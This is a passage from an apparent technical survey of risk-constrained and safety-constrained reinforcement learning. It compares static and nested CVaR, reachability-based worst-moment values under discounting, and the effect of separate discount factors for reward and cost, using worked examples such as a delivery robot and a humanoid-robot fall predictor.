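Adding up the CVaR of each day leads to the opposite error. At α = 5%, each day of B has a CVaR of $950, so without discounting the sum is $19,000 and A looks better. But the sum would also be $19,000 if the 20 days were independent, each with its own 4.75% chance of a payment, even though the worst 5% of totals would then average only about $3,300. The sum is too high in that case because adding CVaRs treats all the bad days as if they came together.

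### Judging the total, then judging it again

A static CVaR gives the right value in both cases, $19,000 for B and $3,300 for the independent days. Static measures become a problem when the agent has to act during the run.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* gives an example with a limit on the variance of the total cost. The first step costs 0 or 10, with equal probability. If it costs 10, the second step also costs 10. If it costs 0, the agent can choose a second cost of 10 or 20. Choosing 10 gives a total of 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent must choose 20, which adds 10 to the cost of the runs that started at 0 just so that every run totals 20.

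CVaR never favours a higher cost in this way, but static measures can also reverse their ranking of two options. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) gives an example with two tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. One option costs 100 if the tosses differ and nothing if they match. The other always costs 50. The risk of each option is the higher of its expected costs under the two possible chances of heads.

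Before the first toss, the chance that the tosses will differ is 48% for either coin, so the first option has a risk of 48 and looks better than the certain cost of 50. After the first toss, whichever side came up, the worst-case chance that the second will differ is 60%. The first option's risk is then 60, so the certain cost looks better, and the decision maker can foresee this change of mind from the start.

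### Working back from the end

A nested measure avoids the reversal. The risk after the first toss is 60 in both cases, so the nested risk before it is also 60, and the certain cost of 50 is the better choice throughout.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, call a risk measure time-consistent if it meets the following condition. When two plans cost the same up to some later step, and one is less risky from then on in every possible situation, that plan must also be less risky now. They cite a proof by Andrzej Ruszczyński that, under weak assumptions, only nested measures have this property. His *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) introduced Markov risk measures, which are nested measures in which the risk of the next step depends on the current state and action but not on the earlier history.

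The best plan then follows from a recursion much like the one for expected cost:

> V(s) = minimum over actions a of: ρ( c(s, a) + γV(s′) )

Osogami proves that this works if ρ has three properties. Raising a cost must never lower the risk. Adding a fixed amount to the cost must raise the risk by exactly that amount, which is why the agent doesn't need to track the costs it has already incurred. Multiplying all costs by a positive number must multiply the risk by the same number, so the discount factor can move outside ρ.

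CVaR has all three properties. ERM lacks the last one, so it becomes less risk-averse at later steps when ρ is applied to a discounted total. In the nested formula, however, ERM can use the same β at every step. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot from the earlier example then treats its shortcut as equivalent to a guaranteed cost of 7.70 at every step, so it plans to always take the detour and keeps to that plan.

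Nested and static CVaR can differ even without discounting. In Osogami's example, a traveller doesn't know the day before a trip what the traffic will be like. With probability 0.9 it is normal and the trip takes 10 minutes. With probability 0.1 it is busy and the trip takes between 20 and 80 minutes, all equally likely. Let α be 0.5.

- Static CVaR: the worst half of all trips consists of the busy ones, which average 50 minutes, and some normal ones. Its average is (0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 18 minutes.
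- Nested CVaR: just before departure, the traveller knows the traffic. The CVaR is 10 minutes if it is normal and 65 if it is busy, the average of the slower half. Applying CVaR again the day before gives (0.1 × 65 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 21 minutes.

The nested figure is higher because it counts only the slowest half of the busy trips, although busy trips are already among the worst.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that the nested and static versions are equivalent without discounting, which is true of ERM but not of CVaR, as this example shows. This equivalence makes ERM attractive for undiscounted costs, but ERM can't express every reasonable preference. Osogami adds a second route that takes 0 to 20 minutes in normal traffic and exactly 50 in busy traffic. Both routes average 14 minutes. Some of his colleagues preferred the first and some the second, but under ERM the second is better for every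 β above zero. Under nested CVaR the first is better, at 21 minutes compared with 22.

An agent can also learn some nested measures without a model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) uses the expectile, the estimate that minimises squared error when underestimates weigh more than overestimates. If underestimates weigh nine times as much, a 5% chance of a cost of 1 has an expectile of 0.32. The agent learns the expectile with almost the same update as in ordinary Q-learning, but makes larger corrections when the cost is higher than estimated. CVaR doesn't minimise any average error of this kind, so the same update doesn't work for it.

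### How caution builds up over a long run

Suppose each of 100 independent steps has a 5% chance of a cost of 1, and α is 0.1. Half of the worst tenth of outcomes for a single step have a cost of 1, so the step's CVaR is 0.5. Because the steps are independent, the nested measure adds 0.5 for each one and reaches 50. The static CVaR, which is the average total cost in the worst tenth of runs, is only about 9.

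| Steps | Average total | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 62 | 500 |

Over a long run, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the ratio of the static CVaR to the average moves closer to 1. For the nested CVaR, this ratio stays at 1/α, or ten. When steps are independent, the nested CVaR equals the sum of the step CVaRs, so it also treats bad luck at one step as if it came with bad luck at all the others.

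The gap can be much larger if one rare event leads to another. Suppose an accident with a cost of 100 requires three failures in a row, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. The accident occurs in one run out of 1,000, so the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. In the nested calculation, the worst tenth of outcomes after two failures is the accident, so the risk there is 100. The worst tenth after one failure is a second failure, so the risk there is also 100, and so is the risk at the start. Adding another such failure to the chain would divide the static figure by ten but leave the nested one at 100.

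The same problem arises in finance. *Time-consistency of risk measures with GARCH volatilities and their estimation* (2015) models losses with changing volatility. In that model, the nested value at risk at the 97.5% level grows more than twelvefold from one period to ten. For independent, normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, static value at risk would grow only about 3.2-fold.

Iancu and colleagues report that managers, too, felt such measures could be "overly conservative", but they also show that a nested CVaR can be lower than the static one. Suppose half of all runs cost exactly 50, while each of the others has a 5% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 50 in both groups, so the nested CVaR is 50. In the worst tenth of all runs, however, a quarter cost 100 and the rest cost 50, so the static CVaR, which is their average cost, is 62.5.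 This plan would therefore meet a limit of 55 on the nested CVaR but exceed the same limit on the static CVaR.

A nested limit therefore can't simply replace a static one, even if the designer accepts the extra caution. Iancu and colleagues prove that replacing CVaR with the worst possible cost in the last stage does give an upper bound on the static risk, which is 100 in this example. Using the plain average in either stage gives a lower bound. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation of why WCSAC exceeded its limits.

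### What discounting changes

With discounting, nested risk can't exceed 1/(1−γ) if no step costs more than 1, however long the run. If every step has a 5% chance of a cost, discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers the nested CVaR of 100 steps from 50 to about 32. The nested CVaR of an endless run with the same discounting is 50, which is still about six times its static CVaR of about 8.

Discounting also makes the calculation easier. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) shows that the discounted recursion converges over an infinite horizon and that at least one optimal policy doesn't depend on time. Nested CVaR keeps the agent equally cautious at every step when it chooses between two options, but a limit on the discounted total still allows it to postpone harm.

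Without discounting, the nested risk can be infinite even for runs that are usually short. Suppose every step costs 1 and the run has a 50% chance of ending after each step. The average cost is 2 and the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5.25. In the nested calculation, the worst tenth of outcomes at every step consists only of runs that continue, so the nested risk V must satisfy V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) calls a system risk-transient if its nested risk over an infinite horizon is finite, and derives conditions for this. For a run with a constant chance of continuing and α = 0.1, the nested risk is finite only if that chance is below 10%.

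A third option is to divide the nested risk by the number of steps, as Delage does for tasks that never end. In the example with a 5% chance of a cost, this gives 0.5 per step however long the run is.

### What does a nested figure mean?

In the example, the static CVaR of 9 is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, and an inspector can check it by sorting recorded runs by cost. The nested CVaR of 50 isn't the average cost of any tenth of the runs, since the chance that 100 steps cost 50 or more is about 7 × 10⁻³⁸. An inspector couldn't find it by sorting runs either, because it depends on how risky the future looked at each step. Delage lists being easy to interpret as an advantage of static measures and being hard to interpret as a drawback of nested ones.

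Any measure of this kind, including CVaR, equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability models. For CVaR, the set contains every model that multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α. A static CVaR applies this limit once to the whole run, so at α = 0.1 no complete run can become more than ten times as likely. A nested CVaR allows a new change at every step. In the example, the chance of a cost rises from 5% to 50% at each of the 100 steps, which raises the expected total from 5 to the nested CVaR of 50. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* develops this connection with robust planning, which prepares for the worst model in a set.

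A nested limit is therefore a reasonable requirement if the designer fears that the model underestimates every hazard by up to a factor of ten. If the designer trusts the model and worries about bad luck, the relevant number is 9.

### A limit that changes with the state

Chow and Pavone use a nested measure as a constraint. Their agent optimises an expected total while keeping the nested risk of its undiscounted costs within a limit. The current limit, b, becomes part of the state, like the remaining budget in earlier methods. At each step, the agent picks an action and a new limit b′ for every state that might come next, subject to

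> c(s, a) + ρ( b′(s′) ) ≤ b

No new limit may be lower than the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from that state.

One of their examples is a machine that may need maintenance. It keeps working with probability 95% after maintenance and 80% without, and a breakdown costs 1. They measure risk as the average cost plus a multiple of the average amount by which the cost exceeds that average. If the multiple is 1, the risk is 0.0975 with maintenance and 0.36 without. A risk limit between these two values makes maintenance necessary, and no plan can meet a limit below 0.0975. Larger problems are hard to solve because the agent has to choose a separate limit for every possible next state, and the resulting optimisation problem is generally not convex.

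If ρ is the expectation, the rule gives the same numbers as Haviv's example, where possible harm in region 1 tightens the limit for an agent that never went there. If ρ is CVaR at α = 0.1, the risk at the start is 0.2 whatever the agent does at y, because the worst tenth of runs all end in region 1, with 20% bad time. So no plan meets the original limit of 0.125, but with a limit of 0.2 the agent may choose the higher-reward action b.

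*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, also by Chow and Pavone, applies the rule to the lottery version, with expected costs and a 10% chance of winning. The chance of bankruptcy must not exceed 30% on average.

| | Chance of bankruptcy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Winner squanders | 100% | 50 |
| Winner saves | 5% | 30 |
| Loser squanders | 40% | 20 |
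| Loser saves | 20% | 10 |

The best plan within the limit is for winners to squander and losers to save. The average chance of bankruptcy is then 28% and the average satisfaction is 14. If the limit stayed at 30% after the draw, winners would have to change their plan. The paper avoids this by giving each branch a new limit, equal to the risk of its own part of the plan plus whatever risk the whole plan left unused. Here 2 percentage points are unused, so the limit becomes 102% for winners and 22% for losers. The plan is now time consistent, but only because the winners' limit no longer rules out any plan.

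The paper gives a different solution, in which everyone saves and the limits are 16.5% for winners and 31.5% for losers. This is a mistake, because the average satisfaction is only 12. But the limits are sensible. They stop winners from squandering, and they match what soft budget-tracking would set by adding the unused risk to the safest plan instead of the most rewarding one.

With a 10% chance of winning, CVaR at α = 0.1 also stops winners from squandering, since they would make up the whole worst tenth of outcomes, for a risk of 100%. But if the chance of winning is only 1%, the worst tenth consists of one part winners who squander and nine parts losers who save, and its average chance of bankruptcy is (0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.2)/0.1 = 28%. This is the same risk as under the average limit with a 10% chance of winning, so CVaR allows squandering too, but only when winning is ten times as rare.

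## What changes when safety depends on the worst moment instead of the sum?

The budgets in earlier sections mostly limit costs that add up over a run. Engineers who design safe controllers often score a run by its most dangerous moment instead. A sum suits harm that accumulates, such as gearbox wear or a worker's radiation exposure, where ten hours at a low level may count as much as one hour at ten times that level. It suits collisions less well, because a robot can pass within ten centimetres of a vase a thousand times without harm, as long as it never touches the vase.

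### The worst-moment value

The safety margin l(s) is positive if state s is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. The states with l(s) ≤ 0 form the safe set. If a car has to stay at least one metre from a wall, l can be 1 minus its distance from the wall in metres. Then l is −29 at 30 metres and +1 at the wall.

A state in the safe set can still be hopeless. If the car drives towards the wall at 20 metres per second and its brakes take off 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres it has a comfortable margin, but it will hit the wall whatever it does. The value of a policy therefore looks at the whole future:

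> V(s) = maximum over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s

The lowest V that any policy can achieve is called the Hamilton–Jacobi reachability value, after the equations that give it in continuous time. If this value is zero or less, some policy keeps the agent safe for ever. For the car, the value is +1 at 30 metres and −9 at 50 metres, where the car can stop with nine metres to spare.

In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) use this value to split the agent's task in two. Where the agent can stay safe, it maximises reward using only actions that keep it safe. Elsewhere, it tries to minimise the worst future violation. The safe actions may fall into separate groups. For example, a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two actions leads straight into it. Their policy can therefore represent several groups of good actions.

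A cost limit of zero also forbids every unsafe step. But cost is zero everywhere in the safe set, while the margin measures how close the agent is to danger even there, so the agent can learn from near misses. A drawback of a maximum, as of a chance constraint, is that ten equally bad collisions count the same as one.

Standard solvers compute the value on a grid of states. Like the linear program for cost budgets, they become impractical when there are many state variables, so researchers try to learn the value from experience.

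### Why learning needs a discount

For a fixed policy, the value satisfies a simple equation, in which s′ is the next state:

> V(s) = max( l(s), V(s′) )

Other functions also satisfy the equation. Suppose a robot stays parked in a place with a margin of −1. Its true value is −1, but the equation becomes V = max(−1, V), which every number from −1 upwards solves. If a neural network starts with an estimate of +1, updating with this equation never corrects it. The update is not a contraction, which would shrink the gap between any two estimates by a fixed factor each time.

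In 2019, Jaime Fisac and co-authors proposed a discounted version, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, write as

> V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ max( l(s), V(s′) )

This update is a contraction with factor γ. For the parked robot, −1 is now the only solution, and an initial estimate of +1 becomes 2γⁿ − 1 after n updates.

### The crash 69 steps away

The discount also changes the answer. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in k steps, and the margin is −1 until the crash and +1 from then on. At the crash, V is 1. One step earlier it is −(1−γ) + γ = 2γ − 1, and each further step back multiplies V + 1 by γ. So

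> V = 2γᵏ − 1

This is positive only while γᵏ is above one half. At γ = 0.99, the state therefore counts as safe if the unavoidable crash is 69 or more steps away. The threshold is 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 693 at γ = 0.999. If γ is the chance that the run continues after each step, the threshold is the smallest number of steps at which the run is more likely to end before the crash than to reach it.

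The discounted value is never higher than the true one, so the only possible error in an exact solution is labeling a doomed state safe.

The threshold also depends on how the designer scores a crash. At γ = 0.99, with a margin of +10 after the crash instead of +1, a state counts as unsafe up to 238 steps before the crash. With +0.1, it counts as unsafe only up to 9 steps before. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number does not change these distances, because V is multiplied by that number too and keeps its sign.

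### Raising the discount factor during training

The usual response is to start training with a low γ and gradually raise it towards 1, so that the network learns about imminent dangers first and more distant ones later. In the version that Chen and colleagues use as a baseline, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, which moves the threshold in the crash example from 7 steps to 69.

Raising γ slows learning, as it does with discounted sums. The parked robot's false alarm takes 69 updates to turn negative at γ = 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. These numbers match the crash example because the formula is the same. If γ is high enough for the network to detect danger 693 steps ahead, the network also needs 693 updates to correct a false alarm. Some of the distortion remains if γ stays below 1, but as γ approaches 1, the equation approaches the undiscounted one, which has many solutions.

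*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes similar difficulties with methods that use margins to learn to reach a target without entering an unsafe area. Stable training requires starting with an ordinary reward and then gradually increasing γ, and the result is sensitive to the shape and scale of the margins.

### Looking further ahead in each update

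Chen and colleagues keep the discount but base each update on more than one step. Their method picks a random number of steps n, continuing after each step with probability q (λ in the paper), so that n averages 1/(1−q). It then takes the worst margin the robot recorded over those n steps. With probability γⁿ, it also includes the network's estimate for the state where the steps end.

The update is provably a contraction for any γ below 1, and its solution provably approaches the true worst-moment value as q approaches 1. The designer can therefore improve accuracy by moving q closer to 1, without doing the same to γ.

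If q is 0, n is always 1 and the average target is exactly the 2019 equation. For larger q, their equation still gives a threshold in the crash example, but a later one. Their proof also shows that each update multiplies the largest error by at most (1−q)γ/(1−qγ).

| q | γ | Largest error after one update, relative to before | A crash this many steps away first counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | at most 0.99 | 69 |
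| 0 | 0.999 | at most 0.999 | 693 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | at most 0.50 | 167 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | at most 0.09 | 798 |

The last row has a longer horizon than the second and converges much faster. But it requires recordings of about 1,000 consecutive steps on average, and targets based on long stretches tend to be noisier.

The experiments used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. Chen and colleagues trained it to walk in simulation, then disturbed it at the start of each episode. A network predicted from each state whether the robot would fall or, in one task, be hit by a ball. The table shows how much of the longest possible warning time the network gave, and how many doomed states it labelled safe.

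| Method | Flat ground: warning | Missed | Rough ground: warning | Missed | Balls: warning | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.99 | 99.98% | 0.2% | 97.9% | 6.5% | 99.4% | 6.1% |
| q = 0.5 | 56.5% | 31.9% | 52.4% | 45.5% | 44.8% | 48.0% |
| q = 0 | 26.4% | 47.4% | 22.0% | 60.2% | 23.9% | 59.6% |
| 2019 equation, γ from 0.9 to 0.99 | 22.1% | 49.3% | 21.9% | 59.7% | 22.6% | 60.5% |
| Supervised learning with the outcome known | 99.99% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 2.7% | 99.7% | 2.1% |

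The improvement is very large, but the distortion from discounting is probably not the main reason. Limiting n to 50 steps hardly changed the results, which suggests that most accidents followed soon after the disturbance, within the effective horizon of γ = 0.99. The one-step methods more likely failed because each update passes information about an accident back only one step, and training lasted only 2,000 updates. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

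Chen and colleagues also tested the networks on a real robot that people pushed or threw balls at. With balls, the method gave 74% of the possible warning time, compared with 14% for the 2019 equation. With pushes on flat ground, the figures were 81% and 62%. A shorter lookahead with q = 0.5 did slightly better on these pushes, at 84%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings make distant events harder to predict, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls accurately. They recommend an average lookahead close to the usual time to failure. The method only evaluates an existing policy, so another method has to choose the actions.

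### Discounting without changing the sign

Another solution is to discount the margins themselves, because multiplying a number by γᵗ never changes its sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, take such a value from earlier work by Jason Choi and colleagues and derive an update rule for it. For a fixed policy and one step at a time, with positive margins meaning unsafe, it comes to

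> V(s) = max( l(s), γ V(s′) )

The solution is the largest discounted margin, γᵗ l(sₜ), over the whole run. In the crash example, V is γᵏ, which is positive however far away the crash is. The update is still a contraction with factor γ, so El-Hajj and colleagues get a unique solution, and it has the right sign at any discount factor.

However, the exact sign can be hard to use. If a run stays safe for ever, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so V is exactly 0 for every safe state and no longer shows how much room the agent has. At γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps before a crash has a value of 0.0066, which is too close to 0 to distinguish from a safe state if a neural network's estimates are off by 0.01. When solved exactly, this equation still classifies that state correctly, unlike the 2019 equation.

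El-Hajj and colleagues tested this update on two small problems with known dynamics, bringing a moving mass to a target and steering a car with constant speed and limited turning around a circular obstacle. The learned values closely matched those from standard solvers, and for the car, the boundary between safe and doomed states also matched well. They show this in plots but give no error figures. Only the car problem tests the boundary, because the moving mass can reach its target from anywhere. They leave open whether training a network with this update always converges to the right solution.

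### Getting to safety in time

Yun and colleagues ask instead whether the agent can reach a base set of states where it is certain to stay safe. For a drone, this could be a small range of positions and speeds around a steady hover, within which a simple controller can provably keep it. The value is 1 in the base set, 0 in an unsafe state, and γV(s′) anywhere else. The starting state's value is therefore γᴺ if the agent reaches the base set safely after N steps, and 0 if it fails first or never arrives.

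When actions have predictable results, the states with a positive best value are exactly those from which the agent can arrive safely, for every γ between 0 and 1. Discounting only adds a preference for arriving sooner. With random results, a state would have a positive value even if the chance of arriving safely were only 1%.

A value of γᴺ is tiny for distant states, as in the previous method, but Yun and colleagues use the learned value to train a backup policy that heads for the base set, not to decide what is safe. At every step of the task, the system simulates this backup policy over a fixed horizon and changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep a safe return available. Mistakes in the learned value can worsen the backup policy and make the agent more cautious, but they don't undermine the guarantee. A horizon that is too short also makes the agent more cautious, because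 the system then rules out some recoverable states. With the 2019 equation, by contrast, a short effective horizon makes doomed states look safe.

In the two main tests, the path the agent had to follow left the safe set by design. A vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a curve that swung out to 2.5 metres. A drone had to stay under a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

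| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

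The learned backup policy helped because it could rescue the agent from more states. It could rescue the drone from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy, and the difference was largest near the ceiling. In a separate vehicle test with a longer horizon, its safe region covered 98% of the largest possible one in the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined.

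The safety comes from the correction at every step. When Yun and colleagues removed it after training, none of the drone's episodes were safe. Adding it only after training restored full safety, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the correction was used from the start of training. The guarantee requires an accurate, deterministic model of the dynamics, and they have not yet tested the method on a real vehicle or drone.

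### Combining a sum with a worst moment

Most tasks still need a sum for the reward, even if safety depends on the worst moment. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put both into one value, J. With positive margins meaning unsafe, their equation is

> J = (1−γ) min( r, −l ) + γ min( r + J′, −V )

Here J′ is the expected joint value of the next state, and V, from the 2019 equation, is the worst-moment value of the agent's current policy. If −l and −V are both large, the formula reduces to r + γJ′, the ordinary rule for discounted reward. If V is positive, −V caps the second part at a negative value, however large the future reward. The agent learns J and V together, updating V faster because V has to keep up with changes in the policy. An adversary also disturbs the agent during training.

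The cap can get in the way when the agent is safe. If the agent expects a future reward of 100 and −V is 1, the formula cuts the 100 to 1. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply all margins by a large number K. Their proof that the agent reaches the best safe reward requires

> K ≥ (2−γ) R / ((1−γ) m)

where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest −V that a safe policy can have in any recoverable state. For R = 1 and m = 0.1, K has to be at least 1,010 at γ = 0.99 and 10,010 at γ = 0.999. So a higher γ, which reduces the distortion in V, requires larger margins. Rao and colleagues warn that large margins can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they set K as high as training allows.

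Their proof of safety also assumes that V is clearly positive for every action that could take the agent to a state where it can no longer guarantee its safety. The crash example breaks this assumption at γ = 0.99 if the crash is 69 or more steps away. A small risk can also break it, because the equation averages over possible next states. If an action leads to a value of +1 with 10% probability and −1 otherwise, the average is −0.8, and the action looks safe. A larger K doesn't help in either case, because it doesn't change the sign of V.

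The neural-network version, JointSAC, nevertheless had almost no violations in 11 simulated running and balancing tasks. Its average cost per episode never exceeded 0.03 over five training runs with 300 test episodes each. On one HalfCheetah speed-limit task, it earned a reward of 2,238 with zero cost. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,296 with an average cost of 0.36, and a separate safety filter that steps in near the limit earned 1,152 with zero cost. PPO-Lagrangian's lead was larger on Walker2d, where it earned 3,963 compared with JointSAC's 2,870, but with an average cost of 0.25.

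None of the tasks required the agent to navigate around obstacles. The tail limits that Tetteh and Fleming tested had failed on tasks that did, so navigation would be a harder test of this method.

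## How do the discount factor and horizon change what the agent chooses?

Suppose the delivery robot has a round of 20 steps and a cost budget of 4. Each fast step still adds one unit of reward and one of cost compared with a slow step. Without discounting, the robot can take its four fast steps at any time. Discounting only reward or only cost determines when it takes them.

Suppose the designer discounts only the reward, with a discount factor of 0.9. A fast step at time t, counting from 0, then adds 0.9ᵗ to the reward but always uses one unit of budget. Early steps add the most, so the robot drives fast for the first four steps and slowly afterwards.

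Now suppose the designer discounts only the cost. Every fast step adds 1 to the reward but uses only 0.9ᵗ of the budget, so the last steps are the cheapest. The last n steps together use

> 0.9²⁰⁻ⁿ + … + 0.9¹⁹ = 10 × (0.9²⁰⁻ⁿ − 0.9²⁰)

This is 3.57 for n = 13 and 4.10 for n = 14, so the robot waits and then drives fast in the last 13 steps. If it can randomise, it also drives fast on the step just before those with probability 0.81, which uses the remaining 0.43 of the budget.

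| Discount factor for reward | Discount factor for cost | Best plan | Undiscounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any four fast steps | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | fast in the first four steps | 4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | fast in the last 13 steps, and usually in the one before | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any plan with a discounted cost of 4 | 4.9 to 13.8 |

In general, a fast step at time t earns (γ/γ_c)ᵗ of reward per unit of budget. This ratio falls over time if γ is lower than γ_c, so the robot takes its risks early, and it takes them late if γ is higher. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ doesn't change this order. When only the cost is discounted, the weight on a unit of actual harm equals the right λ, 1.88, at the first step but falls to 0.25 by the last.

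A longer round can also change how many fast steps the robot takes. With 40 steps instead of 20, the robot that discounts only reward still takes four fast steps, while the one that discounts only cost takes at least 31.

### Separate discount factors for reward and cost

Two quantities can warrant different discount factors. Feinberg and Shwartz note in *Mixed Criteria* that interest rates reduce the value of future money, while technical progress lowers the price of computing power at an unrelated rate. For a delivery company, interest is a reason to discount revenue but not injuries.

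The best policy may then have to change over time. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, also by Feinberg and Shwartz, proves that if any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy follows a fixed, deterministic rule from some step onward. Before that step, the rule may depend on time and be partly random, but the randomness adds at most as many actions as there are constraints.

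Suppose the robot's run never ends, the reward discount factor γ is 0.99, the cost discount factor γ_c is 0.9 and the budget is 4. The best rule that ignores time is to drive fast with probability 0.4 at every step, which earns a reward of 140. The best plan overall, which appeared in the earlier discussion of discounted budgets, is to drive slowly for eight steps, fast with probability 0.29 on the ninth, and fast forever after that. It earns 191.6, close to the 200 that the robot would earn without any limit. If the two discount factors are swapped, the robot drives fast for four steps and almost always slowly after that.

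*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* similarly proves that when the objective is a sum of rewards with different discount factors, there may be no fixed rule, even a randomised one, that comes close to the optimum. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost while limiting another with a different discount factor.

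When all discount factors are equal, a fixed rule can be optimal, but it may have to randomise at every step. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that there is also an optimal policy that eventually stops randomising. For the robot with γ = γ_c = 0.9, one such policy could be to drive fast for four steps, randomise on the fifth and drive slowly from then on.

Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, explains that the quantity with the highest discount factor eventually determines the agent's choice. In the example with γ = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.9, the right λ is 2.14. Driving slowly for one step sacrifices one unit of reward, measured at that step. Avoiding all future cost saves at most 2.14 × 10 = 21.4 at the start, but this saving shrinks relative to reward by a factor of 1.1 at every step. After 33 steps it is below 1, so driving slowly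 can no longer be worthwhile. The robot stops driving slowly after only nine steps because the calculation assumes the largest possible saving.

A cost with a lower discount factor than the reward eventually affects only choices between actions that are equally good for reward. If cost has the higher discount factor, the agent eventually minimises cost and uses reward only to break ties. Both conclusions require finitely many states and actions. Giving cost the higher discount factor is usually safer, although it encourages the agent to take its permitted risks early.

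Combining a discounted reward with a limit on long-run average cost causes a different problem. Suppose the average cost must not exceed 0.4 per step. A long-run average ignores early costs, so the robot can always earn more reward by driving fast for longer before slowing down to meet the limit. But driving fast forever breaks the limit, so there is no best plan. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* found that an optimal policy may also fail to exist when the objective is a weighted sum of discounted and average reward. Feinberg and Shwartz consider it more natural to represent the long-term goal with a second discount factor close to 1.

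### Discounted reward, undiscounted risk

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, discounts reward but limits the undiscounted probability of ever entering a fatal state. Entering a fatal state therefore counts in full however late it happens, while discounted reward still gives the agent a reason to finish quickly.

Discounting can lead an agent to take risks in order to finish sooner. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on arrival and can choose between a safe route of 20 steps and a shortcut of 10 steps with a 5% chance of a fatal crash. The shortcut is worth 0.95γ¹⁰ and the safe route γ²⁰, so the shortcut is better whenever γ is below about 0.995. If the chance of a crash is limited to 2%, a robot with γ = 0.99 takes the shortcut 40% of the time, the most the limit allows, while one with γ = 0.999 never takes it.

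*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, by Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, tests this kind of trade-off on a six-by-six grid. Fatal squares line two edges, with one goal next to them and the other in the opposite corner. Each move goes in a wrong direction 21% of the time, γ is 0.9, and the risk from every starting square must stay below 13%. An agent that considers only reward often heads for the nearer, more dangerous goal. Its average value is 0.46, but two starting squares exceed the risk limit. The safest policy meets the limit everywhere and has an average value of 0.442.

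Geibel and Wysotzki looked for a policy between these two by gradually giving reward more weight until the risk from some square exceeded the limit. They considered only fixed rules without randomness, because these are easier to compute and make the agent more predictable. However, the best fixed rule may collect less reward than a policy that changes over time, and the search can oscillate. In this experiment the search converged, and training with a discounted risk led to the same policy.

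### An agent that always gains by waiting

Discounting the cost but not the task can have a stranger result. In *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) study an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, minimise its discounted cost. One of their applications is delivering a package while avoiding areas where adversaries may attack.

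In one example, the agent can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1, but it must eventually reach the target with probability 1. If it moves with probability δ at each step, its expected discounted cost is δ/(1 − γ(1−δ)), the same formula as for a steady risk of failure.

| Chance of moving at each step | Average number of steps until it moves | Discounted cost at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
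| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0099 |

A lower δ always reduces the cost, but at δ = 0 the agent never arrives, so there is no optimal policy. Making the agent wait for a fixed number of steps instead doesn't produce one either, because waiting one more step always lowers the discounted cost.

Adding a small cost for waiting may not stop the agent from delaying either. If each step of waiting costs 0.1, waiting forever has a discounted cost of 0.1/(1−γ). For any γ below 0.9, this is less than the cost of moving immediately, so the agent still gains by delaying.

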